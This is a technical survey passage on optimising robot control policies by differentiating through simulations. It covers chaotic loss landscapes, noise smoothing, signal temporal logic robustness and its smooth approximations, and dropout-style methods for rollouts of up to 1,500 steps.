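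They then averaged the loss of 8-step rollouts over many random seeds, which control the noise in the robot's actions. The average was much smoother than the individual curves. Yet at several points along the same line, the variance of the gradient across seeds grew exponentially with the length of the rollout, at a rate that depended heavily on the point.

Averaging over more rollouts cannot offset this growth for long. If the standard deviation of the gradient grows by 10% per step, lengthening the rollout by 100 steps requires 190 million times as many rollouts to keep the same accuracy.

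Metz and colleagues also tried gradient clipping, but no combination of clipping threshold and learning rate they tested gave the Ant a positive score. They tested only one robot in one simulator and published no plot of the result, so another setting might have worked. But PPO easily beat every result they got by differentiating through the simulator, including runs in which they cut the backward pass into shorter pieces.

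The problem also depends on where training starts. When a learned optimiser was trained, many random directions gave flat, well-behaved loss curves, and the published example was chosen from ten candidates because it showed the instability clearly. Earlier researchers had successfully used gradient descent to tune the size of discs in a simulation that packs them into a box, starting close to a stable packing. From random starting positions, small changes led to entirely different packings, and the variance of the gradient grew quickly. Deng deliberately avoided such conditions by testing pathwise gradients on four tasks with smooth rewards and deterministic motion. Even there, his method divides long episodes into segments and clips the gradient.

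### How rough can the objective become?

Randomness between rollouts is not needed to make an objective rough. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, considered a deterministic policy whose rollout never ends. Its total cost is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)$$

where the *discount* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. The states stay within fixed bounds, and $\Lambda$ is again the largest Lyapunov exponent. If $\Lambda < -\ln\gamma$, the discount shrinks faster than nearby trajectories separate, and a small change in the starting state has at most a proportional effect on the cost. For $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, that allows separations to grow by about 1% per step.

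If $\Lambda > -\ln\gamma$, the separation wins:

1. Two trajectories that start a tiny distance $\delta$ apart need about $\ln(1/\delta)/\Lambda$ steps to become clearly different.
2. From then on their costs can differ by a substantial amount at every step, though by no more than the bounds allow.
3. By that time the discount has reduced the weight of each cost to about $\gamma^{\ln(1/\delta)/\Lambda}$, which equals $\delta^{-\ln\gamma/\Lambda}$.

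The total costs can therefore differ by a constant times $\delta^\alpha$, with $\alpha = -\ln\gamma/\Lambda$. Wang and colleagues prove the same bound for small changes in the policy's parameters:

$$|J(\theta') - J(\theta)| \le C\,\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert^{\alpha}$$

A function that satisfies this near $\theta$ is *Hölder continuous* there with exponent $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, halving the distance halves the largest change the inequality allows. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the distance must shrink to a quarter to halve that change, and with $\alpha = 0.15$ it must shrink to about a hundredth. The function has no jumps in any of these cases, but when $\alpha$ is below 1 the inequality does not limit how steep it can be.

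In their simplest example, the policy multiplies a state between −1 and 1 by $\theta$ at each step, and the result is clipped to that range. The cost of each step is the state's distance from zero. If $\theta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, then $\Lambda = \ln 2$ and the exponent is about 0.15. A state that starts at exactly zero stays there and has zero total cost. A state that starts one millionth away doubles at each step until it reaches 1, after 20 steps, and stays there. Their formula gives a lower bound of about 1.1 on its total cost, and adding up the series gives about 1.4. The largest possible total cost is 10.

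| Starting distance from zero | Total cost | Cost divided by distance |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 3.9 | 3,900 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1.4 | 1.4 million |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.48 | 480 million |
| $10^{-12}$ | 0.17 | 170 billion |

The last column would settle on a fixed value if the total cost had a slope at zero. It grows without limit instead.

The theorem gives only an upper limit on an objective's roughness, so it does not by itself prove that the objective lacks a gradient. For example, if every step adds the same amount to the objective, the objective is flat however chaotic the motion is. The clipped example reaches the limit, but only at a start of exactly zero. From any other start, the state soon sticks at 1 or −1, so the objective's slope at that start is finite, apart from a few kinks.

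The evidence for roughness across a region comes from simulations. Wang and colleagues sampled policies from smaller and smaller neighbourhoods of one policy and measured how quickly the spread in their costs shrank. The exponent for this shrinkage was about 0.99 for a single pendulum, which is close to smooth, and 0.43 for the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion. The cost curve of a one-legged hopper was almost straight at $\gamma = 0.8$ and jagged at $\gamma = 0.99$.

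### Differentiable but untrainable

All of this concerns infinite rollouts. Wang and colleagues point out that the objective is smooth for a finite rollout with differentiable dynamics. They sum only the first 1,000 costs in their plots, so the acrobot's jagged curve should also look smooth when magnified enough.

An exact gradient can be accurate over only a tiny range of starting values. If the clipped example stops after 100 steps, its total cost has a slope of about $4 \times 10^{25}$ just above zero. This slope holds only for starting values below about $10^{-30}$, because larger ones reach the clipping limit before the rollout ends. In general, the region where the slope is reliable shrinks roughly like $e^{-\Lambda T}$.

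The same problem applies to a policy parameter. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1 are about $10^{-7}$ apart, so adding $10^{-30}$ to a parameter near 1 leaves it unchanged. Even without rounding, moving the parameter by 1 in steps of that size would take $10^{30}$ updates.

### How noise smooths the objective

Adding noise to a policy's actions during training can make a rough objective usable. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, describe this as blurring, in which the policy's expected cost becomes an average over nearby actions. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the height of a ripple $\sin(kx)$ by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$. With $\sigma = 0.05$, a fine ripple with $k = 100$ shrinks to about four millionths of its original height, while a broad one with $k = 1$ keeps 99.9%.

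They trained the hopper to stand with four levels of noise, and it learned with $\sigma$ at 0.05 and 0.5. At 0.005 the objective remained too jagged, and at 5 the blurring removed the solution along with the ripples. After 100 rounds of training with $\sigma = 0.05$, the policy had moved from a jagged region of the objective to a smooth one, where the hopper's motion was stable. Because the training used likelihood-ratio gradients, this result shows that the blurred objective had a useful slope, but not that differentiating through the rollouts would have found it.

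Training does not always lead to a smooth region. Young and Pugeault's trained walkers remained chaotic even when their only task was to stand. One policy that had learned to walk scored well on average, but tiny changes in the starting position greatly changed its total reward.

An objective can also be hard to optimise when there is no chaos. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues simulated a two-propeller drone moving in a vertical plane. To hover level, the drone needs the same thrust from both propellers, and a slight difference flips it over. The objective has a narrow spike at the best policy, and noise averages that spike away. When training started from that policy, performance collapsed after one round and never recovered.

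### Is variance the main obstacle?

Collisions can also bias the gradient. If a slight shift in the drone's path makes the outcome of a flight jump discontinuously, the derivative of each sampled flight misses the jump, so the pathwise gradient is wrong on average, however many flights we simulate. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, asked whether this bias or high variance does more harm in practice.

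They trained policies for a cart-pole, a hopper and an Ant, making contact 50 times stiffer than in earlier work for the hopper and ten times stiffer for the Ant. Pathwise gradients alone did well on the cart-pole, struggled on the Ant, and did worse than likelihood-ratio gradients on the hopper. Mixing the two estimates at each step, with more weight on the one with lower variance, worked well on all three tasks without any test for jumps. Variance was therefore probably a larger obstacle than jumps in these tasks. In simpler tasks built around sudden changes, such as sliding friction or a ball bouncing off a paddle, weighting by variance was not enough, and methods that detected the jumps did better.

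High variance can also be hard to notice, because a small batch may contain none of the rare, enormous gradients that cause it. Suppose a crash penalty rises from 0 to 1 over a tenth of a millimetre at the pillar's surface, and one flight in 10,000 ends up within that range. In 99% of batches of 100 flights, every flight either clearly misses the pillar or clearly hits it, so all 100 derivatives of the penalty are zero. Their sample variance is therefore zero too, even though they contain no information about how to avoid the crash.

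## Why is a constraint on the whole trajectory harder to optimise than a sum of rewards?

When the objective is a sum of rewards, every step of a drone's flight can contribute to the gradient. Whether the drone ever touches a pillar depends only on its closest approach, so only that step contributes, and a small change in the policy can change which step it is. The outcome may also depend on an earlier event that the drone's current state doesn't record. And a policy that nearly satisfies a constraint still violates it. These problems can occur in a flight of ten steps, but long flights make them worse, because hundreds of Jacobians may separate the step that determines the outcome from the command that caused the violation.

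### Turning a requirement into a number

Signal temporal logic (STL) builds requirements from inequalities of the form $h(s_t) \ge 0$, where $h$ could be the drone's distance from the pillar's surface. The *robustness* $\rho$ of a trajectory is positive if the trajectory meets the requirement and negative if it does not, and its size gives the margin. Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Learning based Policy Optimization for Temporal Logic Tasks*, use the standard rules, in which a window $[a,b]$ counts steps from step $t$:

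| Requirement | Robustness at step $t$ |
|---|---|
| $h \ge 0$ | $h(s_t)$ |
| $\varphi$ and $\psi$ | $\min(\rho_\varphi(t), \rho_\psi(t))$ |
| $\varphi$ or $\psi$ | $\max(\rho_\varphi(t), \rho_\psi(t))$ |
| always $\varphi$ | $\min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho_\varphi(t')$ |
| eventually $\varphi$ | $\max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho_\varphi(t')$ |
| $\varphi$ until $\psi$ | $\max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \min\big(\rho_\psi(t'), \min_{t \le t'' < t'} \rho_\varphi(t'')\big)$ |

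A typical trajectory-level constraint, from *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026), is to reach a goal within five seconds while staying in a safe region throughout. It uses "and" to combine an "eventually" condition (reaching the goal) with an "always" condition (staying in the safe region).

Suppose a drone makes a flight of six steps. Its margin on the pad is the pad's radius minus the drone's distance from the pad's centre, so the margin is positive when the drone is on the pad.

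| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance from the pillar (m) | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Margin on the pad (m) | −3.7 | −2.9 | −2.0 | −1.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

"Always clear of the pillar" has a robustness of 0.4, determined at step 2, and "eventually on the pad" has a robustness of 0.1, determined at step 5. Their combined robustness is the smaller value, 0.1, so the flight succeeds by a margin of ten centimetres.

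If the drone must also stay on the pad for two steps in a row, the requirement has an "always" inside an "eventually". The smaller pad margins in each pair of neighbouring steps are −3.7, −2.9, −2.0, −1.1 and −0.3, and the largest of these is −0.3. Combining this with the pillar margin gives a robustness of $\min(0.4, -0.3) = -0.3$, so the flight fails. Hashemi and colleagues call the step whose margin equals the robustness the *critical time*. It was step 5 for the first requirement and is step 4 for the second.

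### One step supplies the whole gradient

If $t^*$ is the critical time and $h$ the margin that is critical there, the gradient of the robustness is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \rho = \Big(\frac{ds_{t^*}}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla h(s_{t^*})$$

No other number in the table affects the gradient. The clearance from the pillar could fall from 0.4 to 0.1 metres without changing it, because the pad is still the bigger problem. *SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) describes a line of research that replaces minima and maxima with averages to avoid this "locality and masking".

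Suppose the critical time is step 190 of a 200-step flight. The commands just before step 190 affect the state there through short products of Jacobians, so the whole gradient need not vanish. But the first command affects that state only through a product of 189 Jacobians. If the objective were a sum over all the states, the first command would also affect the objective through the states at steps 1, 2 and 3, with hardly any Jacobians in between.

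In a stable loop, an early command can change the sum of the states much more than it changes a late state. If $s_{t+1} = 0.9 s_t + a_t$, adding 1 to the first command raises the sum of the next 200 states by almost 10, but raises the state at step 190 by only about two billionths.

In an unstable loop, the gradient of a sum of rewards explodes too. If the factor is 1.1 instead of 0.9, the same change raises the state at step 190 by about 67 million and the sum of the 200 states by about 1.9 billion. But with a sum, we can discard the long products and keep the short ones, which gives the first command a usable gradient if early rewards are a fair guide to later ones. If only step 190 counts, discarding the long products leaves the first command with no gradient.

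The difficulty comes from the long delay between a command and the step that determines the result, and it can arise without temporal logic. A sum of rewards that stays at zero until the drone lands has the same problem. An "always avoid" requirement whose critical time is step 3 involves only short products. Xiong, Lawson and colleagues (2023), in *Co-learning Planning and Control Policies Constrained by Differentiable Logic Specifications*, observe that the minima and maxima in STL can also make gradients vanish in practice, and recommend softening them.

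### When the critical time changes

A small change in $\theta$ can move the critical time from one end of the flight to the other. When this happens, the robustness stays continuous but its slope jumps, and the new slope can't be predicted from the old one.

Hashemi and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that has a single parameter. The critical time was step 1, and the gradient there pointed towards a larger parameter. Increasing the parameter from 0.497 to 0.507 made step 45 critical instead, and the robustness fell from 8.09 to −6.15. The effect is easy to reproduce, although the formula printed with the example can't produce these values, because the starting state already violates the requirement by more than 10.

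Suppose $\theta$ shifts the drone's path to the right. At step 20 the drone passes a wall on its left with a clearance of $0.2 + \theta$ metres. Deviations grow by 3% per step, so by step 180 the shift is 113 times as large, and the clearance from another wall, on the right, is $5 - 113\theta$. The robustness is the smaller of the two:

$$\rho(\theta) = \min(0.2 + \theta,\; 5 - 113\theta)$$

At $\theta = 0$ the robustness is 0.2 and its slope is 1. Raising $\theta$ to 0.1 lowers the robustness to −6.3, because the drone hits the second wall, whereas extrapolating from the slope would give 0.3. The best possible value is about 0.24, at $\theta = 0.042$, where the two lines cross. The slope is 1 just below that point and −113 just above it. With a step size of 0.01, gradient ascent moves $\theta$ from 0.04 to 0.05 and then to −1.08, which takes the drone through the first wall.

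Critical times can change in a rollout of any length. If deviations did not grow, the second clearance would be $5 - \theta$, the slopes on either side of the crossing would be 1 and −1, and small updates would settle close to the crossing. The long unstable flight makes one slope 113 times as steep as the other.

Hashemi and colleagues repeatedly halve an update that fails to raise the robustness. If even a tiny update doesn't help, they switch to a smooth approximation.

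### What a smooth minimum repairs

*STLCG++* (2025), a method for differentiating STL requirements, lists two common approximations. One is a weighted average, and the other is the *log-sum-exp*, which for a minimum over $T$ margins is

$$\operatorname{softmin}_k(x_1, \dots, x_T) = -\frac{1}{k} \ln \sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{-k x_t}$$

The sharpness $k$ determines how closely it follows the true minimum. The result is never above the true minimum, and it is below it by at most $\ln(T)/k$, which happens when all the margins are equal. Its gradient is a weighted average over all the steps, with weights proportional to $e^{-k x_t}$. For a rollout of 1,000 steps and margins in metres:

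| $k$ | Largest error | Weight of a step 1 cm above the minimum, relative to the critical step | The same, 10 cm above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 m | 95% | 61% |
| 50 | 14 cm | 61% | 0.7% |
| 500 | 1.4 cm | 0.7% | practically zero |

An accurate approximation therefore still gets nearly all its gradient from the critical step and any steps almost tied with it. A softer approximation gets its gradient from more of the flight, but its error can exceed a metre.

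*Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control* (Meng and Fan, 2023) used $k = 500$ to train policies on rollouts of 10 to 25 steps. On its driving task, the trained policy met its requirement 54% of the time with $k = 1$, 95% with $k = 10$, and about 96% with values from 100 to 10,000. According to *STLCG++*, it is common to start training with a soft approximation and sharpen it later.

Smoothing removes the sudden changes in slope because the weight moves gradually from one step to another as the critical step changes. With a soft enough minimum, a step can even affect the gradient before it becomes critical. In the example with two walls, at $\theta = 0$ and $k = 1$, the second wall has less than 1% of the weight. But its slope is 113 times as steep, so it cancels 93% of the slope from the first wall, and the next update is much smaller. With $k = 500$, the second wall's weight is effectively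 zero, and the drone can still overshoot into it.

The Jacobian products remain. The gradient of the smoothed robustness is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \tilde\rho = \sum_t w_t \Big(\frac{ds_t}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla h(s_t)$$

where the weights $w_t$ add up to 1. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) makes the same point for four kinds of smooth approximation: their derivatives are plain numbers that rescale the gradients of the individual parts. Each $ds_t/d\theta$ still contains its full product of Jacobians, and if that has exploded, a weight of 1% does little to contain it.

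In long rollouts, smoothing can also shift weight from the samples that violate a constraint to harmless ones. Damera and colleagues simulated a robot arm that must stay out of a zone reserved for a person until it has picked up a part. The arm strayed into the zone for 18 or 19 samples on the way, then waited just outside it. They kept the largest possible error of the log-sum-exp fixed and lengthened the task from 10 to 80 seconds. The violating samples' share of the weight fell from 22% to 4%. The violation came early and the extra time was all waiting, so the chain of Jacobians leading to the violation did not get longer. The share fell because the log-sum-exp averaged over more harmless samples.

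Damera and colleagues then optimised the arm's torques directly, without training a policy. With a version of the log-sum-exp that never exceeds the true robustness, the median number of updates before the first satisfactory trajectory rose from 4.5 for a 10-second task to 17 for a 40-second one. With their own approximation, which gives zero weight to every sample beyond a threshold, the median was one update for both tasks. The drawback is that this approximation ignores a sample beyond the threshold even when it is about to become critical. They also point out that whether the extra weight moves the arm out of the zone depends on the dynamics.

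### A yes-or-no answer has no slope

Instead of a margin, we could score each flight 1 for success and 0 for failure, so that the average score is the probability of success. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, show why differentiating individual flights then fails. Let a flight succeed when $\theta + w \ge 0$, where $w$ is a random gust from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At $\theta = 0$, half of all flights succeed. At $\theta = 0.1$, 54% do. The true gradient at zero is the height of the bell curve there:

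$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\, \mathbb{P}(\theta + w \ge 0)\,\Big|_{\theta=0} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399$$

If we hold the gust fixed, the derivative for one flight is zero unless $\theta + w$ is exactly zero, which has probability zero. The pathwise estimate is so zero for every flight, and its sample variance is also zero, as it was for most batches in the crash-penalty example. A likelihood-ratio estimate has the correct average. The example has only one step, so the problem does not depend on a long horizon.

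Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025) give a more physical example in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*. A car travelling at 10 m/s must brake to a stop in a parking area between 10 and 20 metres ahead, without running onto the grass beyond it. Braking at a constant rate between 2.5 and 5 m/s² succeeds, and any other rate fails. The probability of success is therefore flat except for jumps at those two rates. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin soften each yes-or-no condition by passing its margin through a sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1. This creates a usable slope around the jumps, but the gradient remains small over most of the range.

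Experiments on simulated robots compared the softened rewards with yes-or-no rewards, using two algorithms that differentiate through short stretches of the simulation. Neither algorithm found a reasonable policy for a running cheetah or a four-legged Ant with yes-or-no rewards, but both quickly learned near-optimal policies with softened ones. PPO and SAC, which do not differentiate the reward, performed the same with either kind. The first two algorithms therefore probably failed because of the missing derivatives, not because the tasks were too difficult.

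Maximising the average margin instead of the success rate changes the objective. Suppose one policy clears the pillar by two metres in 60% of flights and crashes in the rest, with a margin of −0.1. Its average margin, or robustness, is 1.16. A policy that always clears the pillar by half a metre never crashes but averages 0.5. For this reason, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) decided against maximising average robustness in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*. Meng and Fan reduce the problem by capping each margin at 0.5. With that cap, the first policy scores 0.26 and the second still scores 0.5.

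### When the current state does not show the past

A sum of rewards splits into the rewards the drone has already collected and those it will collect from now on. The past rewards are fixed, and the future ones depend only on the current state and future actions. A critic can therefore predict the sum of future rewards from the current state, and training can stop the backward pass there.

With a trajectory-level constraint, the past and the future may not separate as they do in a sum of rewards. Suppose two drones are at the same place with the same velocity at step 150, but one hit the pillar at step 80 with a margin of −0.1. If both have a smallest future clearance of 0.5, their robustness for the whole flight is −0.1 and 0.5 respectively. A critic that receives only the current state must predict the same value for both. If the two histories are equally common, the best average prediction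 is 0.2, which is wrong for both drones.

For simple requirements, this is easy to fix. The best robustness that the drone can still achieve for "always avoid" satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_a \min\big(h(s),\, V(f(s,a))\big)$$

which has a minimum where the usual equation has a sum. Only one number from the past matters, the smallest clearance so far. So, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions for Temporal Logic*, note that similar equations are well established for reaching a target and for reaching one while avoiding obstacles. They define value functions on the whole history of states to handle more complicated requirements, such as visiting one place and then another.

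Even a correct value function can lead to a bad policy if there is no deadline. In a counterexample by So and colleagues, a system at position 0 can move to position 1 at any step and must eventually do so. Waiting one more step doesn't lower the best achievable score, so a policy that always picks an action with the highest value may wait forever. The drone's ten-second limit prevents this endless waiting.

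Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai warn that using robustness as a reward can destabilise methods that learn a value function, and may even make them diverge. One remedy is to add the full history to the state, but this quickly becomes impractical. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin use 37 numbers to describe the Ant at each step, and their rollouts last 1,024 steps, so a full history would contain almost 38,000 numbers. For many requirements, a compact memory of the relevant events can replace the full history.

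History dependence can occur in a flight of any length, but it matters most in long ones. Backpropagation through the complete rollout handles it correctly because the program has stored every state. When the flight is long enough for that gradient to explode, the natural solution is to cut the backward pass short and use a critic to predict the rest. The critic then needs information about the past.

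### When a small error breaks the constraint

A policy that earns 99% of the best possible reward is usually good enough. With a constraint, the policy that uses the least energy or time often lies on the boundary of what is allowed, because any extra clearance means a longer route. A small error in the gradient can then leave the policy violating the constraint.

Damera and colleagues show this with a simulated wheeled robot that must stay out of a red disk until it reaches a green one. They optimised its controls to minimise effort, starting from a path that cut 1.5 centimetres into the red disk. An "until" requirement contains a maximum over the possible arrival times, and 21 of these were tied. A log-sum-exp overestimates a maximum, here by ten centimetres, so the smoothed robustness of the starting path was positive. The optimiser reduced the effort further and returned a path that satisfied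 every smoothed constraint but cut 5.8 centimetres into the red disk.

Two approximations that never exceed the true robustness kept the robot 4.5 and 8.7 centimetres outside the disk. But such an approximation also rejects safe paths whose clearance is smaller than its error, and in a tight space it may reject every safe path.

Another defence is to train the policy to satisfy the requirement with a margin. Meng and Fan stop penalising a trajectory once its smoothed robustness reaches a chosen threshold. On their driving task, the policy trained with a threshold of 0 met the requirement in 79% of new cases, compared with 96% for a threshold of 0.5. A policy trained only to reach the boundary has no margin for approximation error or for situations absent from training.

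Bias can also change where training ends up. Suh and colleagues found that training with a biased pathwise gradient can settle in a different local minimum from training with an unbiased likelihood-ratio gradient. This can happen in a single step, but long horizons increase the risk because common treatments for exploding gradients, such as cutting the backward pass, introduce bias.

### What an additive budget avoids

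Suppose the drone receives a penalty of $(0.5 - d)^2$ at each step when its clearance $d$ from the pillar is less than half a metre, and zero otherwise. The total penalty, averaged over flights, must stay below a limit. Every step within half a metre now contributes to the gradient, so the gradient no longer depends on a single critical time that can jump. The average remaining penalty depends only on the current state and the policy, so an ordinary critic can predict it.

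The other difficulties remain. Differentiating the total cost produces a product of Jacobians for each pair of a command and a later state. If the cost counts steps in contact with the pillar, its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The limit is also a boundary, so a biased gradient can leave the policy's total cost above it.

The budget also allows trade-offs that the original requirement rules out. As So and colleagues observe of sums in general, a trajectory with a large cost can still be optimal if its reward is high enough, so engineers adjust the weights until the behaviour looks right. Here, 25 steps at a safe clearance of 40 centimetres have a total cost of 0.25, the same as one step of contact with the pillar.

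## How long a horizon has direct optimisation of a trajectory constraint handled?

Backpropagation through a complete rollout can train policies on STL requirements that span 1,000 steps when the vehicle moves at the velocity the policy commands. It has failed at 60 steps with ten such vehicles to coordinate. One published figure for the limit, roughly 100 steps, is not based on any measurement.

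Meng and Fan trained on rollouts of 10 to 25 steps, and the experiment in *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* used 25. Hashemi and colleagues reached 1,500 steps by changing how the backward pass treats most of the commands.

### Freezing most of the commands

Hashemi and colleagues call their method controller network dropout, after a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. One training iteration works as follows:

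1. Run the current policy through the whole task, store every state and command, and find the critical time.
2. Pick a few earlier steps at random, always including step 0. The critical time always marks the end of the sample.
3. At the picked steps, treat the command as the policy's output, which depends on $\theta$ and on the state. At every other step, treat it as a fixed number, equal to the command the policy has just issued.
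4. Backpropagate from the margin at the critical time and change $\theta$ slightly.
5. Repeat all this with new random picks, 30 times for the drone landing described below and 60 times for a 1,000-step car task. Keep the accumulated change if it raises the robustness.

If even a much smaller change doesn't raise the robustness, the method switches to smooth robustness. It then divides all the steps into groups that share only step 0, applies the same freezing to each group, and adds up the gradients. The 1,000-step task has 200 groups of five.

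Their small example has ten states, numbered 0 to 9, and nine commands: 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.8. Suppose step 6 is the critical time and the random picks are steps 0, 1 and 3. With $F_\theta$ again standing for the policy and the dynamics together, the backward pass runs through

$$\tilde x_1 = F_\theta(x_0), \qquad \tilde x_3 = f(F_\theta(\tilde x_1),\, 0.2), \qquad \tilde x_6 = f(f(F_\theta(\tilde x_3),\, 0.4),\, 0.5)$$

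The constants are the commands from steps 2, 4 and 5. The policy issued those commands, so every state keeps its correct value and only the derivatives change. The parameters now enter three times instead of six. The effect of the first command passes through the policy's reactions at steps 1 and 3, instead of at steps 1 to 5.

A frozen command cannot react to the state, so the closed-loop Jacobian at that step loses its second part and only $\partial f/\partial s$ remains. If each step had an independent probability $p$ of being picked, the Jacobians in the chain would average

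$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s} + p\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\frac{\partial \pi_\theta}{\partial s}$$

Dropout therefore weakens the policy's contribution but not that of the physics. If a state stays where it is unless the policy moves it, and the policy enlarges every deviation by 10% per step, the full product over 1,000 steps is about $10^{41}$. With five picked steps, as in the 1,000-step car task, it is at most $1.1^4$, or about 1.5.

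Freezing would not help if the physics itself enlarged deviations, as a collision does. Freezing also distorts the gradient of a stable loop. Under a policy that shrinks every deviation by 10% per step, the first command has practically no effect on step 1,000. The frozen gradient still gives that command at least $0.9^4$, or 66%, of its original effect, because it leaves out most of the corrections that cancel the effect.

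### A car on a course that grows

Hashemi and colleagues studied the effect of the horizon by training a policy for a Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle moving on a flat surface. The standard Dubins car has a limited turning rate. In their version, the policy sets a new speed and heading at every step, so the car is effectively a point that moves at a commanded velocity.

The car starts at one corner of a square course. It must be inside a small goal near the opposite corner at some step in the last tenth of the rollout, and never enter a square obstacle directly between the start and the goal. In the table below, "plain" means ordinary gradient ascent on the smooth robustness, with backpropagation through the whole rollout. The full algorithm combines dropout with the critical time and the fallback to smooth robustness. It can also use waypoints, a rough path that the designer sketches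 in advance. The entries give the number of iterations until robustness became positive, or the best robustness found within 8,000 iterations.

| Horizon | Plain | Dropout alone | Full algorithm, no waypoints | Full algorithm, waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| 50 | 73 | 53 | 20 | 25 |
| 100 | 152 | 105 | 204 | 157 |
| 500 | failed (−1.59) | 3,237 | 2,569 | 624 |
| 1,000 | failed (−11.49) | failed (−88.42) | 812 | 829 |

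An iteration with dropout takes much longer than one of plain gradient ascent. At 100 steps, plain gradient ascent finished in 9 seconds, dropout alone in 113 seconds, and the full algorithm in 79 to 91 seconds. Hashemi and colleagues accept that the full gradient is the better choice as long as it causes no numerical problems.

Dropout alone did badly at 1,000 steps, where the near edge of the goal is 87.5 units from the start along each axis. If the robustness measures distance along the axes, as is usual for a rectangular region, a car that never moved would score −87.5. The best policy that dropout alone found scored slightly lower. Plain gradient ascent also failed, but it brought the car to within about 11 units of satisfying the requirement.

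The table shows a clear change between 100 and 500 steps, but Hashemi and colleagues also changed the initial weights, using one set for the three short horizons and another for the two long ones. They also enlarged the course in proportion to the horizon, so its side grew from 1 unit to 100. The policy passes the car's position and the step number through 20 tanh units. Unless something rescales these inputs, large values push the units towards their flat ends, where the derivative is close to zero. Training can then stall even if no gradient explodes between steps.

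Each entry is also a single result from a single starting position, so the table doesn't show how much the outcome varies. The variation could be large, since without waypoints the full algorithm needed three times as many iterations for 500 steps as for 1,000, although both runs began with the same weights.

### A 1,500-step landing

The longest task is a drone landing that lasts 75 simulated seconds. The drone takes off 40 metres from a building 30 metres high, passes it without touching it, and lands on a moving platform on the far side between steps 1,100 and 1,500. The same network steers both the drone and the platform.

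Hashemi and colleagues switched off parts of the algorithm in turn and stopped each run after 300 iterations. Every run started with a robustness of −47.8.

| Waypoints | Critical time | Dropout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | solved in 84 iterations |
| off | on | on | solved in 107 iterations |
| on | off | on | −0.74 |
| off | off | on | −1.32 |
| on | on | off | −4.52 |
| off | on | off | −11.89 |

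(The caption of the original table says that every run used dropout. This must be a slip, because the entries and the surrounding text treat it as switched off in the last two.)

Without the critical time, the random picks can miss the step that determines the robustness, and those runs ended just short of success. The runs without dropout are more surprising because they used the full gradient, and with waypoints the robustness still rose from −47.8 to −4.52. The algorithm rejects most updates that lower the robustness, so even a poor gradient could make some progress. But the robustness covered nine-tenths of the distance to zero in 300 iterations, which suggests that the full gradient often pointed in a useful direction. More iterations might have satisfied the constraint.

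The policy's commands set the drone's acceleration directly, so the physics alone cannot make the gradient explode. If the gradient did explode, the policy's reactions must have caused it, and dropout weakens those reactions.

### Failure to train is not a gradient measurement

Hashemi and colleagues attribute the failures on long horizons to vanishing and exploding gradients. They report robustness, iteration counts and running times, but no gradient norms, so their results don't show whether the gradient exploded, vanished or stayed moderate. Optimisation could also have failed with a moderate gradient. For example, the critical time might have kept changing, or the car might have got stuck behind the obstacle, where every small change of route makes things worse and only a larger one helps.

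Recording the gradient's size at each horizon, with the same initial weights and several repetitions, would distinguish between these explanations. Metz and colleagues made similar measurements on the Ant, but with an ordinary loss instead of an STL requirement.

Other results from Hashemi and colleagues show that the horizon is a poor predictor of difficulty. In one task, a single network steers ten cars to ten separate goals and keeps every pair at least half a metre apart. The task takes only 60 steps, but they couldn't solve it without dropout, whereas plain gradient ascent had steered one car for 100 steps. In another task, a drone whose state has 12 variables flies through three hoops in 45 steps. The full algorithm needed 1,120 iterations, compared with 84 for the 1,500-step landing.

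In the 25-step experiment in *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis*, a car must pass an obstacle on the way to its goal. The best route passes to the right when the car starts at an angle of 0 or 30 degrees, but to the left when it starts at 60 degrees. Somewhere between 30 and 60 degrees, the best route jumps from one side to the other, and a single network has trouble learning both. This difficulty doesn't come from the length of the rollout. The paper handles it by sorting similar routes into four groups and training a separate network for each.

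### A thousand steps without dropout

The best evidence against a fixed limit comes from the "Grad" baseline in *TGPO*. Meng and colleagues use it to compare direct optimisation with their own method, which divides a task into timed subgoals. The baseline runs a deterministic policy for the whole horizon, computes a smooth robustness, and backpropagates through every step.

Meng and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 1,000 steps in their simplest environment, where the policy sets the velocity of a point in a plane every 0.2 seconds. The five tasks require the point to visit or stay in certain regions during set time windows while avoiding obstacles. They report that Grad kept its performance as the horizon grew tenfold, while three reinforcement learning baselines that had performed well at 50 and 100 steps got much worse.

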